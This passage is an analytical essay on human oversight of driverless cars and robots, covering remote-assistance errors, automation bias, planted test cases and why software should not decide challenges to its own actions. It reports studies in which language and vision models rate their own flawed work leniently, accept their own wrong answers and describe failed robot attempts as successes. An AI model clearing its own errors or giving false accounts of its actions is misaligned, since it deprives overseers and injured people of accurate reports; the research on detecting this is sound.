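0.6 × 0.05 / (0.6 × 0.05 + 0.4 × 0.95) = 7%,

which is about 70 times the 0.1% threshold above. A second "No" from an independent agent brings it down to 0.4%, which is still too high. Two agents looking at the same obstructed video would not be independent anyway. On these figures the car should keep waiting and looking, whatever the agents say.

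A machine should comply when its reviewer tells it to stop or wait, unless stopping is itself dangerous. When the reviewer tells it to go, it should treat the advice as evidence and remain free to refuse. This rule mostly resolves the apparent conflict between having a reviewer and letting the machine overrule that person. It would also suit a sidewalk robot whose remote worker believes the path is clear while the robot's sensors detect somebody close behind it.

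### Four conditions for effective oversight

Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024) propose a more general test in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*. They argue that a person needs four things to oversee a system effectively, and that these four are enough: causal power, epistemic access, self-control and fitting intentions. Causal power is a real ability to change what the system does or what results from it. Epistemic access is enough knowledge of the situation to recognise the risk and know which action would reduce it. Self-control is the ability to choose an action, carry it through and stay attentive to the task. Fitting intentions means wanting to reduce the risk. On their account, a person who meets the first three conditions is morally responsible, and all four conditions can be met to varying degrees.

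The Austin agent seems to have had causal power over the car, since it moved off after the agent answered. A "Yes" would presumably have kept it waiting, though the NTSB has not said so.

Epistemic access is the condition the agent may not have met. Someone standing on the pavement would have seen strobing lights and two stop arms. Either the screen didn't show them clearly or the agent didn't notice them. Better video would fix the first problem but do little for the second. The agent also needed to know what "No" would make the car do.

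Self-control depends on workload and fatigue, but there is no public information about either for that morning. Waymo's sample shifts last nine hours, and agents can log out for a break at any time. Aurora's specialists work 12-hour shifts, with breaks away from their desks. Sterz and colleagues describe a fleet-monitoring job so dull that a normal person's mind wanders, and they would call that oversight ineffective even if the person meant well. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025), which draws on workshops about the overseer's job, also links self-control to a stimulating task and some autonomy.

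Incentives can influence even well-intentioned agents, and nothing suggests that this agent had bad intentions. An agent scored on handling time has a reason to answer quickly. Waymo also imposes "instant decertification for mistakes", followed by remedial training. Sterz and colleagues note that accountability can make people more attentive, but warn that someone who must justify every override may stop overriding.

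### Automation bias in experiments

Automation bias probably does not explain Austin, because the agent did not go along with anything the car had done. The danger is greater when the machine proposes an action and a person approves it, which is how May Mobility describes part of its remote assistance. *Trusting the Tool* (2026) divides the resulting errors into errors of commission, in which someone follows wrong advice, and errors of omission, in which someone misses a problem because the machine did not flag it. Remote agents who see a scene only when a car requests help have almost no chance to correct omissions, since a car that misjudges a scene with high confidence may never request it.

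*Don't blame me* (Faas, Uth and colleagues, 2026) reports the experiment closest to remote supervision of a robot. In it, 274 people oversaw a simulated delivery drone through ten 40-second flight videos. Thirty seconds into each video, a sound signalled a critical situation. When the video ended, six possible actions appeared, and participants had up to seven seconds to choose one or reject them all. For some participants, an AI system greyed out actions it classed as unsafe, leaving four, two or one available. In the first nine flights, it never greyed out the correct action.

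Cutting the choices from six to four or two did not measurably improve accuracy. Offering only one option did, but it left the participant nothing to decide. In the tenth flight, every action led to a crash, including those the system recommended. Over the whole study, participants rejected all the options in fewer than 2% of decisions. This is weak evidence of blind trust, because rejecting everything could not have saved the drone, but it suggests that people seldom use a "none of these" button that achieves nothing. The participants were not professional operators, and no real drone was at risk.

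Other results vary widely. *What is Human in Judgment* (2026) found that 9.0% of the general public followed incorrect AI advice, compared with 3.9% of cadets at the US Military Academy. The design could detect only errors of commission. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counted nine studies that found automation bias and four that did not. The four that found no bias all used experts on tasks that suited their work, while many of the other nine paid online workers to judge matters in which they had no stake. Trained remote agents may therefore do better than the laboratory average. Evidence on time pressure is also mixed, and its effect may depend on the task, according to *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), a study of people reading pathology images.

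One countermeasure to automation bias with some support is to have people decide before they see the machine's recommendation. For example, a remote agent could mark what is in the scene before seeing the car's proposed path. Sterz and colleagues note that people like systems less when they have to think first. The AI Act requires less than this. *Automation Bias in the AI Act* explains that providers need only enable overseers to "remain aware" of the bias. A warning in a training course would arguably meet that requirement, but it seems unlikely to help much if agreeing is still the quickest way to clear the queue.

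### Rare errors are easy to miss

People are worse at finding things that rarely appear. *Using Eye Movements to Understand how Security Screeners Search for Threats* describes older research showing that baggage screeners detect a smaller share of targets when 2% of bags contain one than when 50% do. In *Highly dangerous road hazards are not immune from the low prevalence effect*, Song and Wolfe (2024) found the same effect in drivers watching road videos, who missed rare hazards even when the hazards were very dangerous.

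People may also respond more slowly when hazards are rarer. *Can unreliable auditory hazard warnings help the driver* reports experiments in which a sound marked the start of a road hazard. People responded in 0.28 seconds on average when every clip contained a hazard, and in 1.67 seconds when half did. These averages come from separate experiments that also differed in other ways, so rarity may not explain the whole difference. At 35 mph, a vehicle travels about 22 metres in the extra time.

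As the software improves, errors become rarer, which makes reviewers less likely to catch the ones that remain. Sending reviewers only the uncertain cases helps, since a larger share of those should contain errors. But one type of question can still have the same answer almost every time. If 99 of every 100 school bus prompts concern a bus with its lights off, agents will get used to answering "No". Waymo could calculate that proportion from its logs but has not published it.

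### Green's objection

Ben Green, who studies how governments use algorithms, drew a harsher conclusion from earlier evidence of this kind. According to Sterz and colleagues' summary, Green analysed 41 policy documents from around the world and found that many require human discretion or restrict fully automated decisions. Yet people often accept wrong outputs and override right ones, and training them or showing them confidence scores doesn't consistently help. Requiring human oversight can therefore legitimise a flawed system, because having a person present reassures regulators and the public without making the system much safer. Green wants institutions to show that people can oversee a system before relying on them to do so.

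Sterz and colleagues reply that the evidence is mixed. In some studies, human operators did identify errors made by automated systems, and practising on errors introduced deliberately can help people recognise real ones. They also describe a promising way to divide the work, in which the machine produces a set of possible answers that has a chosen probability, such as 95%, of containing the right one. The machine acts on the answer if there is only one, and a person chooses if there are several. For certain tasks this was more accurate than letting the person choose from every possible answer. In the drone experiment, however, narrowing the options improved accuracy only when a single option was left.

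Another reply to Green's objection is that removing the human might be worse, though companies have not published the data that would show this. The objection is convincing against any rule that treats a human's presence alone as a safeguard, but much weaker against an operator that has measured what its reviewers catch.

### Measuring a reviewer with planted test cases

Airports already use a system called Threat Image Projection to measure how well screeners detect threats. The software adds the image of a gun or an explosive to the X-ray of a real bag and tells the screener straight away if they have found a planted threat. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* (Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026) reports that many countries require the system, and that US screeners whose monthly score falls below a standard must take remedial training.

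A driverless car operator could do the same with recorded scenes whose correct answer it knows. The scenes should arrive in the agents' usual queue and on their usual screen, and the answers must go to a scoring system and never to a vehicle. Waymo already trains agents on playback of real events and checks samples of their work. But samples of routine work contain few errors to catch, so they are weak evidence of what share of errors the agents catch.

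Suppose reviewers see 200 planted cases in which the proposed action is wrong, and they identify 150. The estimated catch rate is 150 / 200 = 75%. The usual 95% interval is

0.75 ± 1.96 × √(0.75 × 0.25 / 200) = 0.75 ± 0.06,

or about 69% to 81%. Four times as many cases would halve its width.

The formula assumes that the cases are independent. If ten reviewers handle 20 cases each and some reviewers are consistently better than others, the true uncertainty is larger. With a modest correlation of 0.05 between results from the same reviewer, the interval widens to about 67% to 83%. Estimates for subgroups are even less certain. If only 20 of the 200 cases involve school buses and reviewers catch 15 of them, the school bus catch rate could plausibly be anywhere from the low fifties to almost 90%. An operator that wants a precise catch rate for school buses has to plant far more school bus cases.

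Small tests also make it hard to compare designs. If a new screen raises the score from 150 to 165 out of 200, the 95% interval for that improvement of 7.5 percentage points runs from slightly below zero to about 15 points, so the operator could not rule out luck.

The tests should include sound actions as well as wrong ones, because a reviewer who rejected everything would score 100% on the wrong ones. They can also measure delay. *EmbodiedGovBench* (Qin, Luan and colleagues, 2026) includes robot benchmarks for the time from a request for help to a human intervention, and for whether the robot asked for review when it should have. In simulation, an operator could also send the vehicle a wrong "go" to see whether it refuses.

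Planting cases may itself make reviewers better. Becker and colleagues had students search for two rare letters among similar ones. In the eye-tracking version, 32 students found 68.0% of the real targets in an ordinary session and 75.6% in a session that also contained planted ones. False alarms did not rise significantly. The students missed fewer targets because they looked in the right places more often. In another experiment, a group that saw planted examples of only one of the two letters became no better at finding the other.

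Planted buses may therefore not help an agent notice a flagger with a hand-held stop sign. Operators need to cover many types of error and keep adding new ones, especially after incidents. The measured catch rate would also tend to overstate reviewers' performance after testing stopped, because they would go back to seeing almost no errors. Spotting letters on a screen is very different from watching traffic, so an operator would have to check that the gain carries over.

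### Blame and the moral crumple zone

When live review fails, blame tends to fall on the human nearest the machine. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish calls that person's position a "moral crumple zone". Just as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside, the human absorbs the blame and protects the technology and its makers, despite having had little control over what happened.

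In the best-known driverless car case, an Uber test vehicle killed Elaine Herzberg in March 2018 as she walked her bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The safety driver had been looking away from the road. She pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and received three years of supervised probation. Prosecutors had decided in 2019 not to charge Uber. The NTSB's *Automated Driving Systems Investigations* also lists safety issues with Uber's oversight of the driver, Uber's safety culture, and state and federal policy on testing.

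Both the driver and Uber can be responsible. Watching the road was the driver's job, and she had a brake pedal. But Uber had designed a job that consisted of waiting for rare errors, which the experiments above suggest people do badly. The criminal case dealt only with the driver.

An agent who answers one question from hundreds of miles away has much less control than she did. Faas and colleagues found that people with only one option felt less responsible for a crash than people with a choice, and warn that overseers without a choice can become scapegoats. Waymo's instant decertification could similarly make an agent a scapegoat if it ends the inquiry. Aurora says it investigates what caused an agent's error and may change its tools or processes. It also bars retaliation against staff who report fatigue or safety concerns.

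Planted cases give the operator a fair way to check whether an agent was careless or the screen was bad, because the operator can show the same scene and prompt to 20 other agents. If one of them gets it wrong, retraining the original agent is reasonable. If eight do, the prompt or the video needs fixing, because decertifying the original agent would leave others to make the same mistake.

### California's rules for remote staff

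No federal standard governs remote assistance in the United States, according to Markey's office. California adopted new rules on 28 April 2026. California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026) says the rules set standards for remote operations staff, including licensing qualifications and permitting and training requirements for remote drivers and remote assistants. Companies must also have a person answer calls from first responders within 30 seconds. Some provisions took effect immediately, and others are being phased in.

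Training requirements are not entirely new, since Zoox cited a California rule on them in March. Licensing matters most for Waymo, because about half of its agents work in the Philippines and hold local licences, although Waymo says it trains them on US road rules. Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) adds that all its agents take tests of colour blindness and spatial recognition. These tests seem at least as relevant as a licence when an agent has to read a bus's red lights on a screen.

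The rules may change. Inside Global Tech, a law firm's blog, reports that the California Teamsters union has vowed to sue and that state and federal politicians have promised to overturn them. Licences and training also show only that a person is qualified to start the work. Waymo requires its agents to pass certification tests for each type of request, so the agent in Novi had presumably passed them. To find out whether remote staff catch errors, a regulator could require operators to run planted tests and report the catch rate and number of cases for each type of question.

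## Why a system should not decide challenges to its own actions

Live review will miss some errors, and people harmed by them may ask for a re-examination. Having the software that controlled the machine decide these challenges would break one of the oldest rules in law, that no one should judge their own case. This is true even though the cheapest way to re-examine an action is to feed the recorded scene back to that software and ask whether the action was correct, which could produce an answer within seconds.

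### The rule against judging one's own case

No one may be a judge in their own case. Lawyers often quote this rule in Latin, as *nemo iudex in sua causa*, and a version of it appears in the Roman emperor Justinian's law code. Vermeule (2012), in *Contra Nemo Iudex in Sua Causa*, quotes two reasons that Thomas Hobbes gave for the rule in 1651. The first is that people pursue their own benefit, so a judge with a stake in the case is likely to decide it wrongly. The second is that even if that judge would decide it well, letting one party judge the case would entitle the other party to do the same.

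The English case Dimes v Grand Junction Canal (1852) shows how far the rule extends. Lord Cottenham, the Lord Chancellor, had heard a canal company's case against a landowner while owning shares in the company. Nobody suggested that the shares had influenced him, but the House of Lords held that his financial interest disqualified him anyway. The landowner therefore did not have to prove actual bias, which only Lord Cottenham could really have known about.

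In R v Sussex Justices (1924), magistrates tried a motorcyclist named McCarthy for dangerous driving after a road accident. Their clerk belonged to a law firm acting against McCarthy in a civil claim over the same accident, and the clerk went with the magistrates when they withdrew to consider their verdict. They convicted McCarthy and later swore that they had not consulted the clerk. Lord Hewart, the Lord Chief Justice, believed them but quashed the conviction anyway, because justice "should manifestly and undoubtedly be seen to be done".

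The law does make an exception. Judges with a disqualifying interest may hear a case if virtually every other available judge would share that interest, as Bayer (2007) explains in *The Rule of Necessity*. This exception would not apply to a collision with a delivery robot, since many engineers and investigators have no stake in it.

An operator that would have to pay for a crash has a more obvious interest in the outcome than Lord Cottenham had. But these cases concern courts, and a company answering a complaint is not one. Whether the rule should cover the company or its software depends on the reasons for the rule.

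### Four reasons, tested on a machine

The first reason is that whoever judges a challenge should have no interest in the outcome. The operator has one, because a finding against it may lead to compensation, a recall or the loss of a city permit. Software has nothing to lose, but a self-check will still favour the operator if engineers tune it to reduce payouts or train it on the claims department's past decisions.

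A review is most likely to repeat the original error when the software reviews its own action. Suppose a robot swerves into a mobility scooter because its vision system mistook the scooter for a parked bicycle. Given the same footage, the system will probably make the same mistake and find nothing wrong with the swerve. The operator's engineers can notice the scooter by watching the raw video, but they may repeat the mistake if they rely only on the software's description of the scene.

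The operator and the software both control evidence that a reviewer needs. The operator decides which footage to keep and release, and it can leave facts out of its reports. Cruise, a robotaxi company, did not tell federal regulators in a 2023 crash report that its car had dragged a pedestrian. The software has narrower control, through the log it writes. If it fails to detect a scooter, its list of detected objects won't include one, and a reviewer can't discover the mistake from that list alone.

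Letting a system decide challenges to its own actions reduces public trust. An injured pedestrian who learns that the robot has cleared itself has little reason to believe the result, even if it is right. If people conclude that challenges are pointless and stop filing them, the operator also loses a source of information about the robot's faults.

| Reason | The software | The operator |
|---|---|---|
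| Interest in the outcome | Only if the operator builds it in | Yes |
| Repeated error | Yes | Partly, if staff rely on the software's reading |
| Control over the evidence | Yes, over what it logs | Yes, over what it keeps and releases |
| Loss of public trust | Yes | Yes |

Fixing one of these problems can leave the others in place. If an operator replaces the system's self-check with a review by one of its own engineers, it avoids much of the repeated error, but the reviewer still has a stake in the outcome. An outside firm has no such stake, but it will repeat the error if it only reruns the operator's software on the operator's logs.

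### What repeated error does to a clearance

Suppose that people challenge 1,000 actions, of which 200 were wrong. An independent reviewer clears 10% of the wrong actions and 90% of the sound ones. The reviewer therefore clears 20 wrong actions and 720 sound ones, so 2.7% of the cleared actions (20 / 740) were wrong.

Suppose a system reviews 1,000 of its own actions, 200 of which were wrong. Because it tends to repeat its errors, it clears 80% of the wrong actions (160) and 95% of the sound ones (760). The chance that a cleared action is wrong is then 160 / 920 = 17.4%. It was 20% before the review, so the affected person learns almost nothing from the clearance.

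In this made-up example, a poor self-check can seem reliable. It reaches the right answer in 800 of the 1,000 cases, compared with 900 for the independent reviewer, but a procedure that cleared every action would also be right in 800.

The gap persists when the share of wrong actions changes.

| Share of challenged actions that were wrong | Chance of error after independent clearance | Chance of error after self-clearance |
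|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.6% | 4.2% |
| 20% | 2.7% | 17.4% |
| 50% | 10% | 45.7% |

Running the self-check a second time would help little. If the second run makes exactly the same mistakes as the first, the chance of error stays at 17.4%. Even if the mistakes in the two runs were unrelated, two clearances would lower it only to 15.1%.

A self-check is more useful when it finds fault. In the example, it flags 80 actions as wrong, and 40 of them are. A flag therefore raises the probability that an action was wrong from 20% to 50%, which is a good reason to look closer, while a clearance barely changes it.

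### Models judging their own text and code

The 80% figure needs supporting evidence. Most of the relevant experiments use language models, which are convenient to test because researchers can present the same piece of work to a model as its own or as someone else's.

*Self-Attribution Bias* (Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues, 2026) tested ten models. In one experiment, a model wrote a software patch and rated its correctness, and the researchers ran tests to see whether the patch worked. When the patch was presented in a new conversation as something a user had supplied, the ratings separated working patches from broken ones with an AUROC of 0.99, meaning that a randomly chosen working patch would outrank a randomly chosen broken one 99% of the time. The AUROC fell to 0.92 when the model rated the patch in its next reply and to 0.89 when it wrote and rated the patch in the same reply, with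 ratings rising most for broken patches.

The effect was sometimes much larger. In one setting, a model was five times as likely to approve a patch containing a security flaw. Claude Opus 4 sometimes rated the risk of leaking confidential documents 9 or 10 out of 10 in a new conversation, but 0 when the leak appeared as its own earlier action. Letting a model reason for longer did not consistently help.

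Khullar and colleagues found that moving the action into a new conversation largely avoids the bias, and that the bias often disappears when the model rates someone else's work in the same format. A self-check could therefore score very well when an operator tests it on a standard set of other systems' errors, and still be lenient toward the system's own errors.

In that study, merely stating that the model had written the patch typically changed ratings by less than half a point out of ten. Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges*, got a different result on a more subjective task. Ten models each made 30 selections of 20 story ingredients from a list of 200, then scored all 300 selections on a seven-point scale. Because the ingredients were already written, no model could recognise its own prose.

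Without labels, seven of the ten models gave their own selections higher average scores. This preference disappeared after Chae and colleagues adjusted for the quality of the selections and the severity of each judge, and excluded two models that gave almost everything similar scores. But judges scored a selection about 0.4 points higher when it was labelled as their own than when it was labelled as another model's, regardless of which model had made it. Labels may matter more when quality is a matter of taste than when a patch either passes or fails its tests.

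Some models under-rate their own answers. *UDA* (2025) reports self-preference ranging from −38% to +90% on one benchmark, so an operator has to measure its own system's bias and cannot infer it from an average across models.

Models also have trouble correcting themselves. *Self-Correction Bench* (2025) compares how often a model corrects an error attributed to someone else with how often it corrects the same error in its own output. The resulting "blind spot" was 52.5% for Claude 3.5 Haiku and 41.4% for Claude Sonnet 4. According to *Spectral Origins of the Self-Correction Blind Spot in Autoregressive Generation* (2026), the blind spot averaged 64.5% across 14 open models, and adding the word "Wait" to the model's output reduced it by 89.3%. The models evidently could correct these errors but did not, which suggests that better design could remove much of the problem.

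### Models judging images

A new conversation or an added word can help when the model is able to recognise its mistake, but helps much less when the model misread the scene. *Verification Mirage* (Jin, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) tested this with medical images, which are closer to a robot's camera feed than text is. Six models answered questions about the images, and each then checked its answers in a new context. On average, they accepted 71.0% of their wrong answers, not far from the 80% in the example above.

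All six models were also more likely to accept their own wrong answers than other models' wrong answers, even though the researchers hid which model had written each one. The odds of accepting a wrong answer were 2.32 to 8.53 times as high when it was the model's own. At those odds, a model that accepts 60% of other models' wrong answers would accept between 78% and 93% of its own.

Jin and colleagues then hid the original wrong answer and had the model solve the problem again. In 79.0% of cases it gave the same wrong answer or a compatible one. This strongly supports the repeated-error argument, because the model couldn't see its original answer and so couldn't have been defending it. They also let models revise their answers over five rounds, using the models' own checks as feedback. Depending on the dataset, 66.9% to 96.0% of the initially wrong answers ended up wrong but accepted, and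 only 1.5% to 5.9% were corrected.

Jin and colleagues propose a method that worked better by asking a narrower question. The model identifies a visible detail that would distinguish its answer from a rival answer. A fresh run then examines only that detail, without seeing either answer, and the result decides between the two. This lowered the acceptance of wrong answers by 14.6 percentage points compared with the best alternative that also hid the original answer. However, medical images are hard, and the models accepted considerably fewer wrong answers on everyday images.

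### Robots and the question of success

Robotics researchers face a similar problem when they need to know which of thousands of recorded attempts succeeded. Many now use a vision-language model, which processes both images and text, to judge them. *FailBench* (Navasardyan, Danielyan and Davtyan, 2026) tested 13 such judges on 2,197 attempts by robot arms, of which 1,176 had failed. It reports balanced accuracy, the average of the share of successes and the share of failures that a judge identifies correctly, so guessing scores 0.50.

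The best judge scored 0.77. Judges did well when success depended on which object had moved, and badly when it depended on physical contact, such as whether a peg had gone fully into its hole. None scored above 0.60 on assembly tasks of that kind.

The researchers also read some of one model's reasoning and found that, when in doubt, it tended to conclude that the robot had succeeded. In one recording, a robot drops an apple on the way to a bowl, and the bowl stays empty. The model reported that the apple was clearly visible inside it. In another, grapes seem to be in the gripper from one camera angle, but two other cameras show them on the table. The model again answered that the attempt had succeeded. Navasardyan and colleagues describe this check as informal, but it should worry anyone who reviews collisions, because disputes about collisions are often about whether and how two things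 touched.

Specialised judges can do much better on familiar tasks. The judge in *Guardian* (2025) correctly classified 91% of successful actions and 76% of failed ones. At those rates, if 20% of challenged actions were wrong, an action it cleared would have a 6% chance of being wrong, far lower than with the self-check in the example. But its balanced accuracy averaged only 0.63 across FailBench's wider mix of robots and tasks.

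*RoboJev* (Chen, 2026) reports a similar pattern. Its trained judge reached 95.2% balanced accuracy on 268 new recordings of a robot model it had seen in training. On 459 recordings from unfamiliar laboratories and robots, its AUROC was 0.890, slightly below the 0.900 that the same judge model scored without the special training. The result on unfamiliar recordings is probably more relevant to a sidewalk robot, because its most serious incidents are likely to involve something unfamiliar.

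### From text to physical action

None of these experiments tested a deployed robot deciding a complaint about itself. Most of the robots were tabletop arms, and the judges were separate models rather than the software that moved the arms. The figures should not be used to estimate how often a driverless car would catch its own errors.

The results on self-attribution apply least to embodied systems. They depend on a model reading its own earlier words in a conversation, and a controller that turns camera images into steering commands may have nothing equivalent. The bias could still appear if a language model helps choose an action and an operator then asks it to assess that action in the same session.

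Repeated error applies more readily to embodied systems because it does not depend on language. The same model, given the same input, will repeat any mistake that was not random. A sensor can also cause repeated error. If glare blinded a camera, every model that relies on its footage will lack the same information.

A robot may be a better judge of itself than these experiments suggest, because after a collision it has evidence that it lacked when it chose to move, such as a jolt in its motion sensor or a view from further along the street. Four of FailBench's sources recorded force or sound, but the judges saw only images. A robot that used such data might recognise many of its collisions, although it could not tell from a jolt who had the right of way.

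### Costs of an impartial judge

Vermeule calls the rule against judging one's own case a "misleading half-truth". Public institutions break it constantly, often for good reasons. Federal judges in the United States rule on requests that they step aside for bias, partly because a second judge would need time to learn the case. Many agencies write rules, investigate breaches and decide the resulting cases. In Withrow v. Larkin (1975), the US Supreme Court allowed a state medical board to both investigate and judge doctors. Vermeule argues that anyone who points out a conflict of interest must also ask whether it is avoidable and whether avoiding it would do more good than harm.

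The simplest cost of independent review is money. If it costs $100 a case and a self-check costs nothing, independent review of the 1,000 challenges in the example costs $100,000 more and prevents 140 wrong clearances. It also wrongly finds fault with 40 more sound actions. If each of those mistakes costs $500, independent review pays for itself when a wrong clearance does more than about $860 of harm. By that measure, it is clearly worthwhile for a broken clavicle but not for a late dinner. An automatic first answer seems reasonable for trivial complaints if the person can still take the complaint to an independent reviewer.

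Vermeule's example of a cheap alternative to a neutral judge is local tennis, where players in the early rounds call the balls that land on their own side of the net. This works tolerably because each player depends on the other's honesty for the rest of the match, though he notes that calls become more self-serving towards the end. A pedestrian and a delivery robot do not depend on each other in this way, because only the robot's operator decides disputes and the pedestrian may never meet the robot again.

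A more serious objection is that an outsider could misread log entries that the operator's engineers understand. But the engineers can explain the log to a reviewer without deciding the case themselves. Similarly, US administrative law already bars agency staff who investigate a case from also judging it, although it exempts agency heads.

Vermeule also argues that impartiality can reduce an institution's "energy", meaning its motivation and level of activity. A robot operator might stop looking for its own faults if every fault it found became evidence against it. Serve did find a fault in its own robot after the West Hollywood collision, and a good procedure should not discourage that. It can let the operator investigate and admit fault, and withhold only the power to dismiss the challenge.

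A fleet might repeat an error hundreds of times while a reviewer is still reading the file. The operator should therefore correct the software or suspend the route as soon as it suspects a fault. It can do this without letting the system decide the challenge, because the rule against judging one's own case does not prevent a party from conceding.

Self-checks may also improve. *Learning to Self-Verify Makes Language Models Better Reasoners* (2026) reports that training made even fairly small models much more accurate at checking their own solutions, and that the skill extended to other models' solutions. This weakens any claim that software can never recognise its own errors. However, better self-checking does not remove an operator's interest in the result, and RoboJev shows that training can work on a familiar robot but add nothing on an unfamiliar one.

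### Review by a different AI model

A different model might avoid repeating the error at little extra cost. In *When Does Verification Pay Off?*, Lu, Teehan and colleagues (2025) compared 37 language models on nine sets of problems, including mathematics, logic puzzles and factual questions. They measured a checker's gain as the share of correct answers among those it accepts, minus the share among all answers. By that measure, the independent reviewer in the earlier example gains 17.3 percentage points, raising the share of sound actions from 80% to 97.3%, while the self-check gains 2.6 points.

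In one set of experiments, self-checking produced the smallest gains, and checking by a model from a different family produced the largest. The more alike the solver and the checker were, the less the check helped. Models that were better at solving problems were also more likely to accept their own wrong answers, so a more capable system is not necessarily a better judge of itself.

The benefit looks smaller for robots. In FailBench, the two best judges were each wrong about a quarter of the time. If their errors were unrelated, both would be wrong in about 6% of cases. The measured overlap (cases that both got wrong, divided by cases that at least one got wrong) was 0.27, which implies that both were wrong in about 11% of cases. Each judge therefore shared more than 40% of its errors with the other. A majority vote of the three best judges scored 0.78, compared with 0.76 for the best judge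 alone. The vote scored only 0.55 on assembly tasks.

A second model that reviews a robot's decision needs a different source of information. If it uses the object list that the robot's own software produced, it will miss whatever that software missed. If the operator chooses the model, writes its instructions and can replace it after an unfavourable result, the operator's conflict of interest remains. A second model is best used to sort incoming challenges and to identify passages in the record that a human reviewer should examine.

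### Baseball's automated challenges

In 2026 Major League Baseball began letting players challenge an umpire's decision on whether a pitch had passed through the strike zone, an area above home plate that depends on the batter's height. A machine reviews the challenged decision. Before that, a player who disagreed could do little except argue with the umpire who had made the call.

NBC Sports explains that cameras track every pitch and the umpire must adopt their result, whatever the original call was. The league's guide, *Everything you need to know about the new ABS Challenge System* (2026), reports that challenges took an average of 13.8 seconds in trials. According to the Associated Press' *Robot umpires flip 54% of challenged calls in ABS debut* (2026), players challenged 10,557 calls in the first season, and the system overturned 5,686. Catchers won 59% of their challenges, batters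 49% and pitchers 40%.

Players challenge the calls that look doubtful, and in the 2025 trials they challenged only 2.6% of the pitches on which an umpire had ruled, so the success rate of challenges does not mean that umpires get half their calls wrong. People may likewise be more likely to challenge a robot's bad actions than its good ones. If half of those challenges were justified, the self-check in the example would be only slightly more reliable than a coin toss when it cleared a challenged action.

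In baseball's system, the machine that decides a challenge did not make the original call, so the review is separate from the call even though it involves no human judgment. When a company engineer reviews the company's own robot, a human does the judging, but the review lacks that separation.

| | A person decides | A machine decides |
|---|---|---|
| Separate from the original decision | An outside investigator reviews a robot collision | Baseball's cameras review an umpire's call |
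| Not separate | An operator's engineer reviews the operator's robot | A robot's software reviews its own swerve |

The cameras can replace a human judge because the question is narrow and requires no judgment once everyone accepts the definition of the strike zone and the players' measurements. The zone is 17 inches wide and runs from 27% to 53.5% of the batter's height. The league has independent testers measure the players, and a research institute checks their figures to guard against manipulation.

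Some disputes about robots include questions that measurement can settle. An independent instrument could track wheel rotation to show whether Serve's robot rolled backwards into Chaney's scooter, and it could do so faster and more reliably than a person. But a person separate from Serve needs to judge whether the robot left Chaney enough room on a busy sidewalk and whether stopping abruptly in front of him was reasonable. Those questions have no agreed zone to measure against, and answering them involves comparing his account with the company's.

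The league also kept its human umpires, partly because players and fans wanted to preserve a feel for the game. If the cameras lose track of a pitch, the umpire's call stands. The same rule would not suit robots, because an operator that keeps the record of its own robot's actions would benefit whenever that record went missing.

### What the system may do in a challenge

A system that may not decide challenges to its own actions can still provide useful evidence. The most valuable evidence is its record, including the raw camera footage and sensor data as well as its interpretation of them. The reviewer needs both to find errors of perception by comparing them. In the scooter example, the footage would show a man on a mobility scooter where the system's object list had a parked bicycle.

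The system can also explain its action, but the reviewer should distinguish values logged at the time from accounts written afterwards. Logged values, such as a predicted path or a confidence score, are evidence of what the software computed. An account that a language model writes afterwards is closer to testimony and may contain things that never happened, like the apple in the empty bowl, so each statement in it should point to a moment in the record that the reviewer can check. Asking narrow questions, as Jin and colleagues' method does, also helps. "How wide was the gap between the robot and the wall when it stopped?" is harder to get wrong than "Did the robot act correctly?"

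Finally, the system should report its own suspected errors, including those that nobody has challenged. A robot that blocks a fire truck, for example, can log that it stood in front of a vehicle with flashing lights. When a reviewer finds that one action was wrong, the system can also search the fleet's records for similar ones. In the earlier example, half of the self-reported errors were real, so a report should start a review rather than decide its outcome. If the self-check finds nothing, the challenge should go to the reviewer just as it would have without the self-check.

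## Keeping a record that can decide a challenge

A reviewer who wasn't there has to reconstruct a machine's action from the surviving record of sensor data, logs, software version and human messages. The operator normally holds all of this. If the operator has deleted the part that matters, or doesn't disclose it, even an independent reviewer may clear an action that was wrong.

### What a reviewer needs to see

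If a delivery robot hits a mobility scooter, a reviewer can compare the raw footage with the list of detected objects to see whether the software recognised the scooter. The software's predictions show where it calculated the scooter would go, and the options it compared, with their scores, show whether the robot could have waited and why it didn't. Without these records, the reviewer can't distinguish between faults that look the same to a bystander. The software may have classified the scooter as a parked bicycle, which calls for better perception, or recognised it and still steered the robot in front of it, which calls for a different fix.

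Operators update their fleets often, so the record also needs the exact software version, maps and settings in use at the time. Replaying the scene on newer software only shows what the fleet would do now.

The record needs the accurate time of each message to and from remote staff, as well as its content. In Austin, a remote agent told a Waymo that a school bus had no active signals, and the car then drove past the bus. Waymo's cars often resolve their own requests before an agent replies, so the order of events matters. If a server's clock ran two seconds slow, it would log an agent's 7:55:11 answer at 7:55:09. The answer would then seem to have caused a movement that the car had already begun at 7:55:10. Operators can avoid this by synchronising the clocks and logging the remaining error between them.

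A model's later explanation cannot fill gaps in the record. The Starship robot that reversed towards the woman it had knocked over may have failed to detect her, or detected her and tried to make room, or followed a remote command. A language model could write a convincing account of any of the three, but only values logged at the time can show which is true.

### What existing recorders leave out

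Many cars carry an event data recorder, which stores a few seconds of data about a crash, such as the change in speed and the moment an airbag fired. The UN rules for these recorders do not cover the vehicle's identity, its location, or the date and time of the event, according to *Proposal for a Supplement 1 to the 02 series of amendments* (2026) from GlobalAutoRegs, a site that tracks vehicle regulation. Readings can also be far apart. GlobalAutoRegs describes a proposal to record a car's rate of turn ten times a second instead of twice. At 35 mph, a car travels 7.8 metres between readings at the old rate and 1.6 metres at the new one.

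UNECE's *UN Regulation No 157* (2021), on automated lane keeping, requires a second device, a data storage system for automated driving. It mainly logs when automated driving was on, which helps establish whether the person or the software was in control. But OICA, the international association of carmakers, pointed out in *National/Regional DSSAD requirements and need for harmonization* (2022) that the regulation had no common rules on how anyone could obtain the data.

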